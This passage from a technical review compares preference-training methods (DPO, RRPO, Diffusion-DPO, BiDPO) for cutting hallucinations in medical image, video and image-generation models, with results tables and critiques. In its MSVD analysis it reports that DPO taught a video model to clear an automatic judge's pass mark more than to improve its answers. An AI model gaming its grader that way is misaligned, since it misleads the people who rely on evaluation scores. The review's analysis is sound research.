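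The result on questions is more convincing. On SLAKE's closed questions, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 65.6% with SFT and to 73.1% with MMedPO. MMedPO evidently improves on SFT here, at least for the kind of questions it was trained on.

Both studies also support adding noise to the diseased region rather than the whole image. Zhu and colleagues found a small advantage, at most one point on any dataset. In the newer benchmark, Image-ROI beat Image-Noise on question answering by 1.0 points with LLaVA-Med and 2.8 with HuatuoGPT-Vision.

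### What the expert reviewers found

Kim and colleagues then had a physician in rehabilitation medicine and a medical student compare 40 of LLaVA-Med's captions and 40 of its reports with the reference texts. The reviewers called a misreading severe if it could compromise a diagnosis, and minor if it left the clinical meaning largely intact.

| Task and training | None | Minor | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
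| Captions, no further training | 10.0% | 7.5% | 82.5% |
| Captions, SFT | 0.0% | 15.0% | 85.0% |
| Captions, Text-Hallu | 20.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Captions, MMedPO | 15.0% | 17.5% | 67.5% |
| Reports, no further training | 2.5% | 15.0% | 82.5% |
| Reports, SFT | 5.0% | 17.5% | 77.5% |
| Reports, Text-Hallu | 5.0% | 35.0% | 57.5% |
| Reports, MMedPO | 2.5% | 35.0% | 60.0% |

(The last two rows each leave out one report.) With Text-Hallu, the number of captions with a severe misreading fell from 33 to 20 out of 40, while those with a minor one rose from 3 to 12 and those with none from 4 to 8. Kim and colleagues say that DPO merely shifts errors from severe to minor. That slightly understates the improvement, given how they define the two. SFT achieved nothing comparable on captions, which is the best evidence in their study that the rejected answers contribute something. Still, half of the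 captions contained an error that could mislead a doctor.

After Text-Hallu training, reviewers found fewer severe misreadings in the reports, but automatic scoring showed lower completeness and a slightly higher contradiction score. The first two results are compatible because a report can leave out more and misread less. The automatic scores alone would suggest that DPO made the reports worse.

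The reviewers also sorted basic visual errors into four kinds: mistaking the type of image (such as a pathology slide for an ordinary photograph), confusing left and right or other positions, naming the wrong body part, and giving too broad a location (such as "right lung" for "right lower lobe"). In captions, Text-Hallu cut image-type errors from 11 to 5, but wrong body parts rose from 6 to 11. In reports, overly broad locations rose from 9 to 22 with Text-Hallu and to 24 with SFT. Since SFT produced a similar increase, GPT-4o's faulty answers are unlikely to be the main cause.

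### Pairs that change one attribute

Kim and colleagues built a new set of pairs around these four kinds of error. They listed keywords for each kind and searched the instructions and reference answers for them. An example about a chest CT might contain "CT", "lung" and "right". GPT-4o then changed one of these, say "right" to "left", and kept the rest of the answer, including its length and tone. For the image pairs, they looked for another image that differed in the same attribute, such as one with the disease on the left. Two patients' scans never differ in only one respect, so the image pairs are less exact than the text pairs.

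*CheXPO* (2025) uses a similar approach for chest X-rays. It selects examples that the model gets wrong or answers with low confidence, and its rejected answers contain errors about whether something is abnormal, where it is or how severe it is.

Kim and colleagues trained LLaVA-Med on 10,000 of the new pairs with three losses. One compares answers, one uses only the image contrast, and the third, mDPO, combines the two. The last four columns give accuracy on questions that match each kind of error.

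| Training | All questions | Image type | Left, right and position | Body part | Precise location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 49.8 | 26.6 | 40.3 | 10.0 |
| SFT, general data | 41.0 | 56.2 | 30.2 | 43.2 | 14.2 |
| Text-Hallu, likelihood term | 42.0 | 60.1 | 31.2 | 43.0 | 14.9 |
| New pairs, answers | 45.5 | 69.4 | 35.9 | 45.5 | 20.8 |
| New pairs, images | 45.6 | 69.0 | 36.0 | 45.6 | 20.8 |
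| New pairs, both | 45.4 | 69.1 | 35.9 | 45.5 | 20.9 |

The new pairs beat the best earlier variant by about 3.5 points overall. Changing the loss made a difference of at most 0.2 points, which suggests that the data mattered far more.

It's less clear what in the data mattered. Training with a loss that compares answers and training with one that compares images gave scores within half a point of each other in every column. Both used the same selected images, prompts and preferred answers. SFT could use those too, but nobody ran it on these 10,000 examples, and the model in the SFT row trained on general instructions. Additional training might therefore explain the gains from Kim and colleagues' method, the same objection they raise against earlier variants.

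The four right-hand columns also make the method look better than it is. The same keyword categories were used to select the training pairs and the test questions, so the largest gains come on questions that resemble the training data. The test covers only questions, with no captions, reports or expert review. Absolute scores remain low, and roughly two in three questions about position still get a wrong answer.

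A test with erased lesions bears on the choice between data and loss. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision–Language Models*, used editing software to remove lesions from scans and, as a control, removed a patch of the same shape elsewhere so that the lesion stayed. His main measure is the difference between two rates:

sensitivity gap = rate of "absent" or "refer" with the lesion erased − the same rate with the control patch erased

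A model scores zero if it always reports a lesion or always denies one. The score therefore separates visual discrimination from a tendency to deny that things are present, which has complicated many results on ordinary photographs.

Including the edited images in SFT raised the gap of a four-billion-parameter model from 0.28 to 0.74. Gurram also applied DPO, using pairs with erased lesions, to a model whose SFT had excluded the edited images. On new data from other hospitals, this model's gap was 0.36, against 0.38 for SFT with the edited images. The DPO model claimed to see fewer erased lesions (12.9% against 20.0%) but also recognised fewer intact ones (48.5% against 58.7%). Adding DPO after the full SFT recipe didn't help either.

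Gurram published his criteria before running these tests, which makes the negative results more credible, though he is the sole author and the work is a preprint. The erasures are the main weakness, because two trainee physicians who didn't know which images he had edited still reported the finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images. Some of the answers counted as model errors may therefore be correct. The erasures were most reliable in colonoscopy, where frontier models still reported 45% of the erased polyps as present.

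He also trained simple classifiers on the model's hidden states to check whether it detects more than it reports. The classifiers separated erased from intact lesions about as well as the model's answers did. On everyday photographs, models often mention an object even though they detect that it is missing, and DPO can correct that. If this medical model has little unused visual information, there is little for preference training to bring into its answers.

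### Earlier examinations that never took place

A model reporting on a single chest X-ray sometimes writes that there has been "no interval change", although it has no earlier image to compare. Radiologists usually have earlier images, and *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) describes how models trained on their reports without those images learn to copy the comparisons. In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) found keywords such as "unchanged" or "prior" in 76.3% of the reports in MIMIC-CXR, the usual training dataset, though not every such word refers to an earlier examination. They removed the references from the reports and retrained.

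Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, used DPO instead. The rejected half of each pair was an original report that compared findings with a prior exam. For the preferred half, GPT-4 went through the report line by line. It rewrote "Consolidation has worsened" as "Consolidation is present", and marked lines for deletion if they contained only a comparison.

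They trained on 19,806 pairs and compared ordinary DPO with two versions that give less weight to the lines shared by the two reports in a pair. The table covers 1,383 test studies, except for the last column, which covers 33 studies read by a radiologist or radiology resident. RadCliQ is an accuracy score designed to match radiologists' opinions, and lower is better.

| Training | Lines with a comparison, per report | Reports with one | RadCliQ | Reports with a major error |
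|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 51.6% | 1.38 | 64% |
| SFT on the edited reports | 1.28 | 56.0% | 1.00 | 61% |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.42 | 27.4% | 1.28 | 64% |
| DPO, shared lines at half weight | 0.28 | 20.9% | 1.36 | 85% |
| DPO, shared lines ignored | 0.39 | 25.2% | 1.32 | 70% |

All three DPO versions removed most of the invented comparisons, while SFT removed almost none. The half-weight setting lies between the other two but gave the fewest comparisons and the most errors, so chance probably explains some of the differences among the DPO versions. The counts come from a keyword search, which agreed with the human readers on 135 of 165 reports and mostly overcounted in the rest.

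Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data alone can't solve the problem and that the DPO loss is necessary. Their own figures suggest another reading, because GPT-4 missed many comparisons when it edited the training reports. By the same kind of keyword count, the edited reports still contained 23,169 lines with a comparison, or 1.17 per report. The SFT model's count was 1.28 per report, so it had learned to write reports much like those it trained on. When *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (a 2023 paper on the RadTex model) deleted all sentences that a keyword search flagged and restarted training, invented comparisons fell by 99.8%, though accuracy on clinical findings also fell by 4.0%.

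DPO's main advantage over SFT here is its tolerance of careless editing. A comparison that GPT-4 overlooked appears in both halves of the pair, so its effect mostly cancels, whereas SFT trains the model to reproduce it.

The error seems to be a habit of wording. No detail in a single X-ray could justify "unchanged since the previous examination", so the model can learn to avoid the phrase without looking at the image. A preference that ignores the image is a defect elsewhere, but it is appropriate here because the preferred wording is the same for every image. Ordinary DPO left the share of reports with a major error at 64%, which is consistent with this explanation.

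Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*. Without changing the model's weights, they added the same vector to its hidden states for every X-ray as it wrote the report. A classifier's average score for invented comparisons with earlier scans fell from 0.237 to 0.189, and accuracy on clinical findings improved. The score fell by only about a fifth, but a correction that doesn't depend on the image could hardly work at all if the error came from misreading each X-ray.

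Li and colleagues prefer this approach partly because they can switch it off. They argue that a model trained on reports without comparisons can no longer make valid comparisons when a doctor supplies an earlier image. Training on pairs in which the comparison is always rejected could have the same effect, but Banerjee and colleagues didn't test this.

Some of these phrases also obscure a visual judgement. "Cardiac size is unchanged", for example, doesn't specify whether the heart is enlarged. A model that stops using the phrase must either judge heart size from the X-ray or omit it. Because GPT-4 marked lines like this for deletion, the pairs train the model to omit it.

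## Video and generated images

A video can show whether something has changed, which a single X-ray can't. But someone has to watch the video to judge an answer about it, and the deciding detail may be visible for less than a second. Judging is also harder when the model produces images instead of text. Each pair consists of two pictures made from the same prompt, and faithfulness means matching the prompt. A person comparing them may choose the prettier picture even if it matches the prompt less well.

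### Ranking answers without watching the video

*Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2024) describes LLaVA-Hound-DPO, a model trained on answers that ChatGPT ranked using a detailed caption of each video instead of the video itself. GPT-4V had written captions for 900,000 videos, using ten evenly spaced frames from each. ChatGPT turned 80,000 of these captions into 240,000 questions with reference answers.

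After SFT on these and other data, the model answered 20,000 of the questions six times each. ChatGPT scored each answer from one to five, using the caption, the question and the reference answer. For each question, the researchers randomly picked one answer that scored at least three as the preferred answer and one that scored lower as the rejected one. They dropped questions whose answers all scored at least three or all scored lower, leaving about 17,000 pairs. The scoring cost less than $20, whereas an earlier project had paid $3,000 for 10,000 human judgements.

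The judge can't detect errors in the caption, because the question, the reference answer and the evidence for scoring all come from it. Ten frames from a 30-second video are about three seconds apart. If a woman puts a cup into a cupboard between two of them, the frames may show her only at the open cupboard with the cup in her hand, and GPT-4V may write that she is taking it out. A correct answer that she is putting it away then gets a low score and may end up as the rejected half of a pair.

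ChatGPT can't check details that the caption omits, and MMHal-Bench's text-only judge has the same problem. DPO will teach the model to leave such details out if ChatGPT penalises them, or to make them up if ChatGPT accepts them.

Zhang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's scores for two answers about each of 490 videos with scores from GPT-4V, which looked at the frames. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.47. Excluding ties, the judges preferred the same answer just over 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If the disagreements were random mistakes by ChatGPT, they would weaken the training signal without reversing it. Consistent mistakes are worse, because the model can learn them. The comparison would miss some of these, since GPT-4V may misread the frames the same way when judging as it did when writing the captions.

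On three existing benchmarks of questions about short videos, average accuracy rose from 62.7% after SFT to 70.8% after DPO. ChatGPT grades these answers too, and two other versions of it gave the DPO model 82.0% and 77.6%. The DPO model scored 7 to 10 points higher than the SFT model with all three versions, so the improvement doesn't depend on which one grades the answers. But the reference answers are single words, which makes these benchmarks a poor test of hallucination in longer answers.

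Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote longer questions for the same videos. The same version of ChatGPT that had selected the training pairs graded the answers, with the same pass mark of three. On the new questions for one collection, MSVD, the share of answers that passed rose from 67.0% to 73.6%, but the average score rose only from 3.09 to 3.12. An answer that goes from failing to passing gains at least one point, so the extra passes alone should have added nearly 0.07 to the average. Some other answers must have lost points, so DPO taught the model to clear the pass mark more than it improved the answers overall.

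The experiments also support the case for on-policy preferred answers. Training with the reference answers as preferred and the model's own as rejected lowered average accuracy on the new questions about familiar kinds of video from 66.1% to 62.8%. With the ranked answers, it rose to 75.5%.

The video model could judge its own answers without captions, but *ISR-DPO* reports that such a judge often relies more on linguistic knowledge than on the video, and that repeated rounds of training can produce long, hallucinated answers.

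### Rejected answers from masked and shuffled frames

Many video models barely use the order of the frames. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that on DFEW, a collection of clips for recognising emotions, Qwen3-VL scored 55.1% with the frames in order and 55.4% with them shuffled. Models without a language component did much worse when the frames were shuffled, which suggests that the order contains useful information, even though a smile is often visible in a single frame.

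TOMATO is a harder test because its questions are about motion and order. In *ORDO* (2026), shuffling or reversing the frames lowered the original models' TOMATO scores by only about nine points. After the models were trained with supervision that depended on frame order, the same changes lowered their scores by 24 to 30 points.

Sarkar and Etemad (2025), in *Self-alignment of Large Video Language Models with Refined Regularized Preference Optimization*, generated rejected answers by showing the model damaged videos. They masked 25% to 50% of each frame, shuffled the frames, and asked the model a question with a known answer. They discarded the example if the model answered correctly, and otherwise used its answer as the rejected answer for the intact video. For long answers, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the correct text to include the model's errors, so that the preferred and rejected answers had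 the same structure.

If a shuffled video were used directly as a negative, the loss would also penalise statements that are still true, such as "there is a red sofa", just as it would with a rotated photograph. Checking the answers avoids this problem.

The next table shows what each kind of damage contributed for one model, VideoChat2. TVBench tests temporal understanding and VideoHallucer tests hallucination. Higher scores are better on both. The last column shows the average change across these two benchmarks and two general video benchmarks.

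| Video used to produce the rejected answers | TVBench | VideoHallucer | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 44.0 | 23.1 | – |
| Intact | 40.7 | 16.0 | −3.5 |
| Shuffled | 43.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| Masked | 44.0 | 26.2 | +2.0 |
| Masked and shuffled | 45.8 | 32.9 | +4.1 |

Shuffling the frames alone brought no benefit, possibly because the model is barely sensitive to their order and so makes mostly the same mistakes on a shuffled video as on the original. Shuffling did help when combined with masking, perhaps because a model given less of each frame relies more on the sequence.

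Training on the negatives from intact videos made the model worse, which is harder to explain because these are the model's own errors and should be the most useful ones to correct. Sarkar and Etemad suggest that such pairs generalise poorly. VideoChat2's earlier training also included much of this data, so many of the questions it still got wrong may have faulty reference answers.

Sarkar and Etemad replaced the DPO loss with refined regularised preference optimisation (RRPO). It compares only the phrases that differ between the two answers, and penalises the model when its predictions along the preferred answer move away from the reference model's. The table compares the two losses on pairs from damaged videos.

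| Model | VideoHallucer, before | DPO | RRPO | TVBench, before | DPO | RRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoChat2 | 23.1 | 22.1 | 32.9 | 44.0 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| LLaVA-Video | 50.0 | 53.3 | 55.7 | 51.0 | 51.9 | 51.9 |
| LongVU | 39.2 | 40.9 | 44.0 | 53.7 | 54.3 | 56.5 |

RRPO reduced hallucination much more than DPO did, but on TVBench it clearly beat DPO only with LongVU. Most of the improvement seems to be in what the models claim to see rather than in how well they follow events. Random shuffling worked best for VideoChat2, while shuffling within short stretches worked best for the other two models. The researchers appear to have chosen the shuffling method for each model using the same benchmarks they report, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

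The penalty contributed more to RRPO's improvement than the phrase-level comparison did. RRPO raised LongVU's average over four benchmarks by 2.5 points. The gain was 1.7 points without the phrase-level comparison and 0.6 without the penalty, about the same as with DPO (0.7).

Another way to produce negatives is to drop frames. In *Temporal Preference Optimization for Long-Form Video Understanding* (2025), the model writes the preferred answer from the frames relevant to a question, and the rejected answer from frames that omit some or all of them. Sarkar and Etemad tested a LLaVA-Video model trained this way. It scored 51.1 on TVBench and 50.6 on VideoHallucer, practically the same as before training.

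*Factorized Learning for Temporally Grounded Video-Language Models* (2025) points out that an answer to a degraded video, such as one with missing frames, can be as good as the preferred answer or better. One alternative is to specify the error in advance. *VideoPASTA* (2025) uses a prompt to request rejected answers with errors such as describing consecutive actions as simultaneous. *CounterVid* (2026) also changes the video, contrasting the real one with a generated one that contradicts the answer.

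### The probability of a generated image

Applying DPO to pairs of generated images requires the probability that the model assigns to each image given its prompt. A vision-language model can calculate the probability of an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but a diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, doesn't produce an image token by token, so the image's probability can't be calculated this way.

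A diffusion model learns by removing noise. Training takes a real image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

x_t = α_t x₀ + σ_t ε

The step t determines the proportions of image and noise, and at the last step, T, almost nothing of the image remains. The network receives x_t, t and the prompt, and predicts the noise ε. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, producing a chain x_T, …, x₁, x₀ that ends in the finished image. Many chains can lead to the same image, and the image's probability is the total over all of them. *PopAlign* (2024) explains that this total is intractable to compute.

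Wallace and colleagues introduced Diffusion-DPO in 2023 to avoid this problem. They assign the reward to the whole chain instead of the finished picture. A chain's probability is a product over its steps, so the implicit reward becomes a sum of log-ratios, one per step. But a training pair contains only finished pictures, and finding the chains that might have produced them is just as hard. Diffusion-DPO replaces those chains with noised copies of each picture, which are easy to make.

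The last obstacle is cost, since the margin still averages over all the steps of many chains. This average is inside the function −log σ, which is convex. By Jensen's inequality, moving the average outside can only raise the loss, so the result is an upper bound. Training can minimise the bound by drawing one random step for each pair. Because the noise is Gaussian, each step's log-ratio reduces to a difference between squared errors:

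L = −log σ( −B · [ (e_w − e_w,ref) − (e_l − e_l,ref) ] )

Here e_w is the trained model's squared error in predicting the noise added to the preferred image, and e_w,ref is the reference model's error on the same input. The terms with l are for the rejected image. B combines β, the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) gives the full derivation. Because the noised copies only approximate the model's own chains, L isn't a strict bound on the ideal DPO loss.

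Suppose the reference model's error is 0.20 on both images and B is 20. If training lowers the error on the preferred image to 0.18 and raises it on the rejected one to 0.23, the bracket is −0.02 − 0.03 = −0.05. The margin is then 1.0, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313. Likelihood displacement is possible here too, because errors of 0.21 and 0.26 would give the same loss even though the model would have become worse on both images.

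The error covers the whole picture, so a missing cup in one corner barely affects it. The loss also doesn't specify why the preferred image is better. A model can lower the loss by making soft light and sharp faces more likely whatever the prompt, much as a vision-language model can learn its preference from the text alone.

### When raters choose the more beautiful image

Public datasets such as Pick-a-Pic ask people which of two generated images they prefer. Their choice can reflect beauty, faithfulness to the prompt or both, and the label doesn't record which. For the prompt "three red cups on a green table", a rater may well prefer a beautiful image with four cups to a dull image with three.

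An invented example shows what DPO would learn from such labels. Suppose that in half of the pairs the two images are equally faithful, and raters choose the prettier one. In a quarter, one image is both prettier and more faithful, and raters choose it. In the last quarter, one image is prettier and the other more faithful, and raters choose the prettier one 60% of the time. Beauty then predicts 90% of all the labels. Faithfulness predicts 70% of the labels in the half of the pairs where it differs, and gives no prediction in the other half. A model that learned only about beauty could lower its average loss from 0.693 to 0.325, while one that learned only about faithfulness could get no lower than 0.652. Although the labels favour faithful images on balance, the model can lower its loss more easily by making prettier pictures.

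Near-ties add to the problem. In *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) generated four images per prompt and scored them with ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences. DPO worked best when trained on the pairs with the largest difference in score and worst on those with the smallest. The standard DPO loss treats score gaps of 0.02 and 0.8 as equal preferences, even if the smaller gap is only noise.

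A higher preference score is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, so faithfulness needs separate tests. GenEval has 553 prompts in six categories, including counting, colours and positions, and the model makes four images per prompt, according to *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026). T2I-CompBench covers similar skills with more prompts. For its spatial questions, an object detector draws boxes around the objects and a program compares their centres, as *InfSplign* (2025) describes. These scores depend on the detector, but they don't reward aesthetic qualities such as soft light.

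### Labels and pairs for prompt fidelity alone

Leaving beauty out of the label is the simplest way to separate it from accuracy. *CompAlign* (2025) labels single images instead of pairs. An image counts as a win if its compositional accuracy for the prompt is above 0.5 and as a loss otherwise, however attractive it is. Training on these labels made two older versions of Stable Diffusion more accurate on most kinds of prompt, with a gain of 11 points for one type of spatial arrangement.

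Chen and colleagues narrowed the label to a single skill, such as counting. The model makes 32 images for a prompt, and YOLO, an object detector, counts the objects in each. Their method standardises the scores within the group, as GRPO does, and uses them as weights, so the model learns to denoise images with better counts more accurately and the rest less accurately. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points at counting, and by about the same at rendering text when a text reader was the judge. YOLO also scored the counting test, so part of the gain may come from objects that are easier for YOLO to detect. The text training failed with a weaker model, Wan2.1. Chen and colleagues explain that the method learns only from the model's own images, and the text in Wan2.1's images was too poor to begin with.

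Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Text-to-Image Generation Via Region-aware Bimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, built pairs of captioned images that differ in one detail. They generated images with FLUX.1-dev, a strong open model, and had a detector and a vision-language model write new captions for what the images showed. They then changed a detail in the caption, such as a colour or a number, and had an editing model change the image to match. For pairs that differ in an object's position, they generated both images from planned layouts. A vision-language model checked the results. The dataset contains 57,474 original and 94,502 edited images.

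BiDPO keeps the image fixed and compares captions. It trains the model to denoise the original image better with the original caption than with the edited one, and to denoise the edited image better with the edited caption. Because both sides of each comparison use the same image, the model can't satisfy either one by favouring more attractive images. A general preference for one caption doesn't help either, because each caption is the right one for only one of the images, as with SymMPO's two answers for two images.

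Unlike in SymMPO, the normalising term Z doesn't cancel between two captions, because it depends on the prompt. But the same leftover term appears in both comparisons with opposite signs, which should limit its effect.

Liu and colleagues trained SDXL, an older model, on their data in several ways. The middle columns give T2I-CompBench scores and the last two give GenEval accuracy in percent.

| Training | Colour | Texture | Spatial | Number | GenEval counting | GenEval overall |
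|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9 | 53.1 | 21.2 | 50.1 | 42 | 53 |
| SFT | 58.7 | 52.2 | 21.1 | 50.1 | 37 | 52 |
| Diffusion-DPO on image pairs | 67.4 | 59.4 | 23.4 | 39.3 | 15 | 53 |
| Caption pairs, one direction | 23.3 | 14.6 | 0.3 | 6.1 | 1 | 4 |
| BiDPO | 77.0 | 68.9 | 23.2 | 59.8 | 52 | 61 |
| BiDPO, extra weight on changed regions | 79.4 | 71.4 | 23.4 | 59.3 | 56 | 62 |

Ordinary Diffusion-DPO improved colours and textures but made counting much worse, and the overall GenEval score didn't change. Pairs built for faithfulness are evidently not enough on their own. Liu and colleagues don't explain why counting got worse. If the preferred images were mostly unedited, the model may have learned to avoid traces of editing, just as reward models seem to have learned to recognise edited text.

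Comparing captions in one direction only made the model nearly unusable. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of visual guidance. A more specific reason may be that the model can lower the loss without limit by denoising badly whenever it gets an edited caption. In BiDPO, every edited caption also has a matching picture that the model must denoise well, so denoising badly for edited captions no longer helps.

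BiDPO raised the colour score by 20 points but the spatial score by only 2. It also raised overall preference from 30.2 to 32.9 on HPSv2, an automatic score based on human choices. Improving faithfulness didn't make the images less attractive here, although FLUX.1-dev's better-looking images may have helped.

Part of the paper says that the training captions included T2I-CompBench's test set, which would undermine those results. The appendix says instead that 5,600 captions came from the benchmark's training set. This is probably right, because 5,600 fits eight categories of 700 prompts, and *InfSplign* reports 700 training prompts in the spatial category. Scores on GenEval, which isn't among the listed sources of training captions, also improved.

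Long prompts remain difficult. On the GenEval 2 benchmark, BiDPO raised SDXL's score for individual elements of a prompt from 50.1 to 56.7, but its score for whole prompts rose only from 9.1 to 10.9. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a newer model, improved from 0% to 14.2% on prompts with seven elements and from 0% to 3.3% on prompts with ten.
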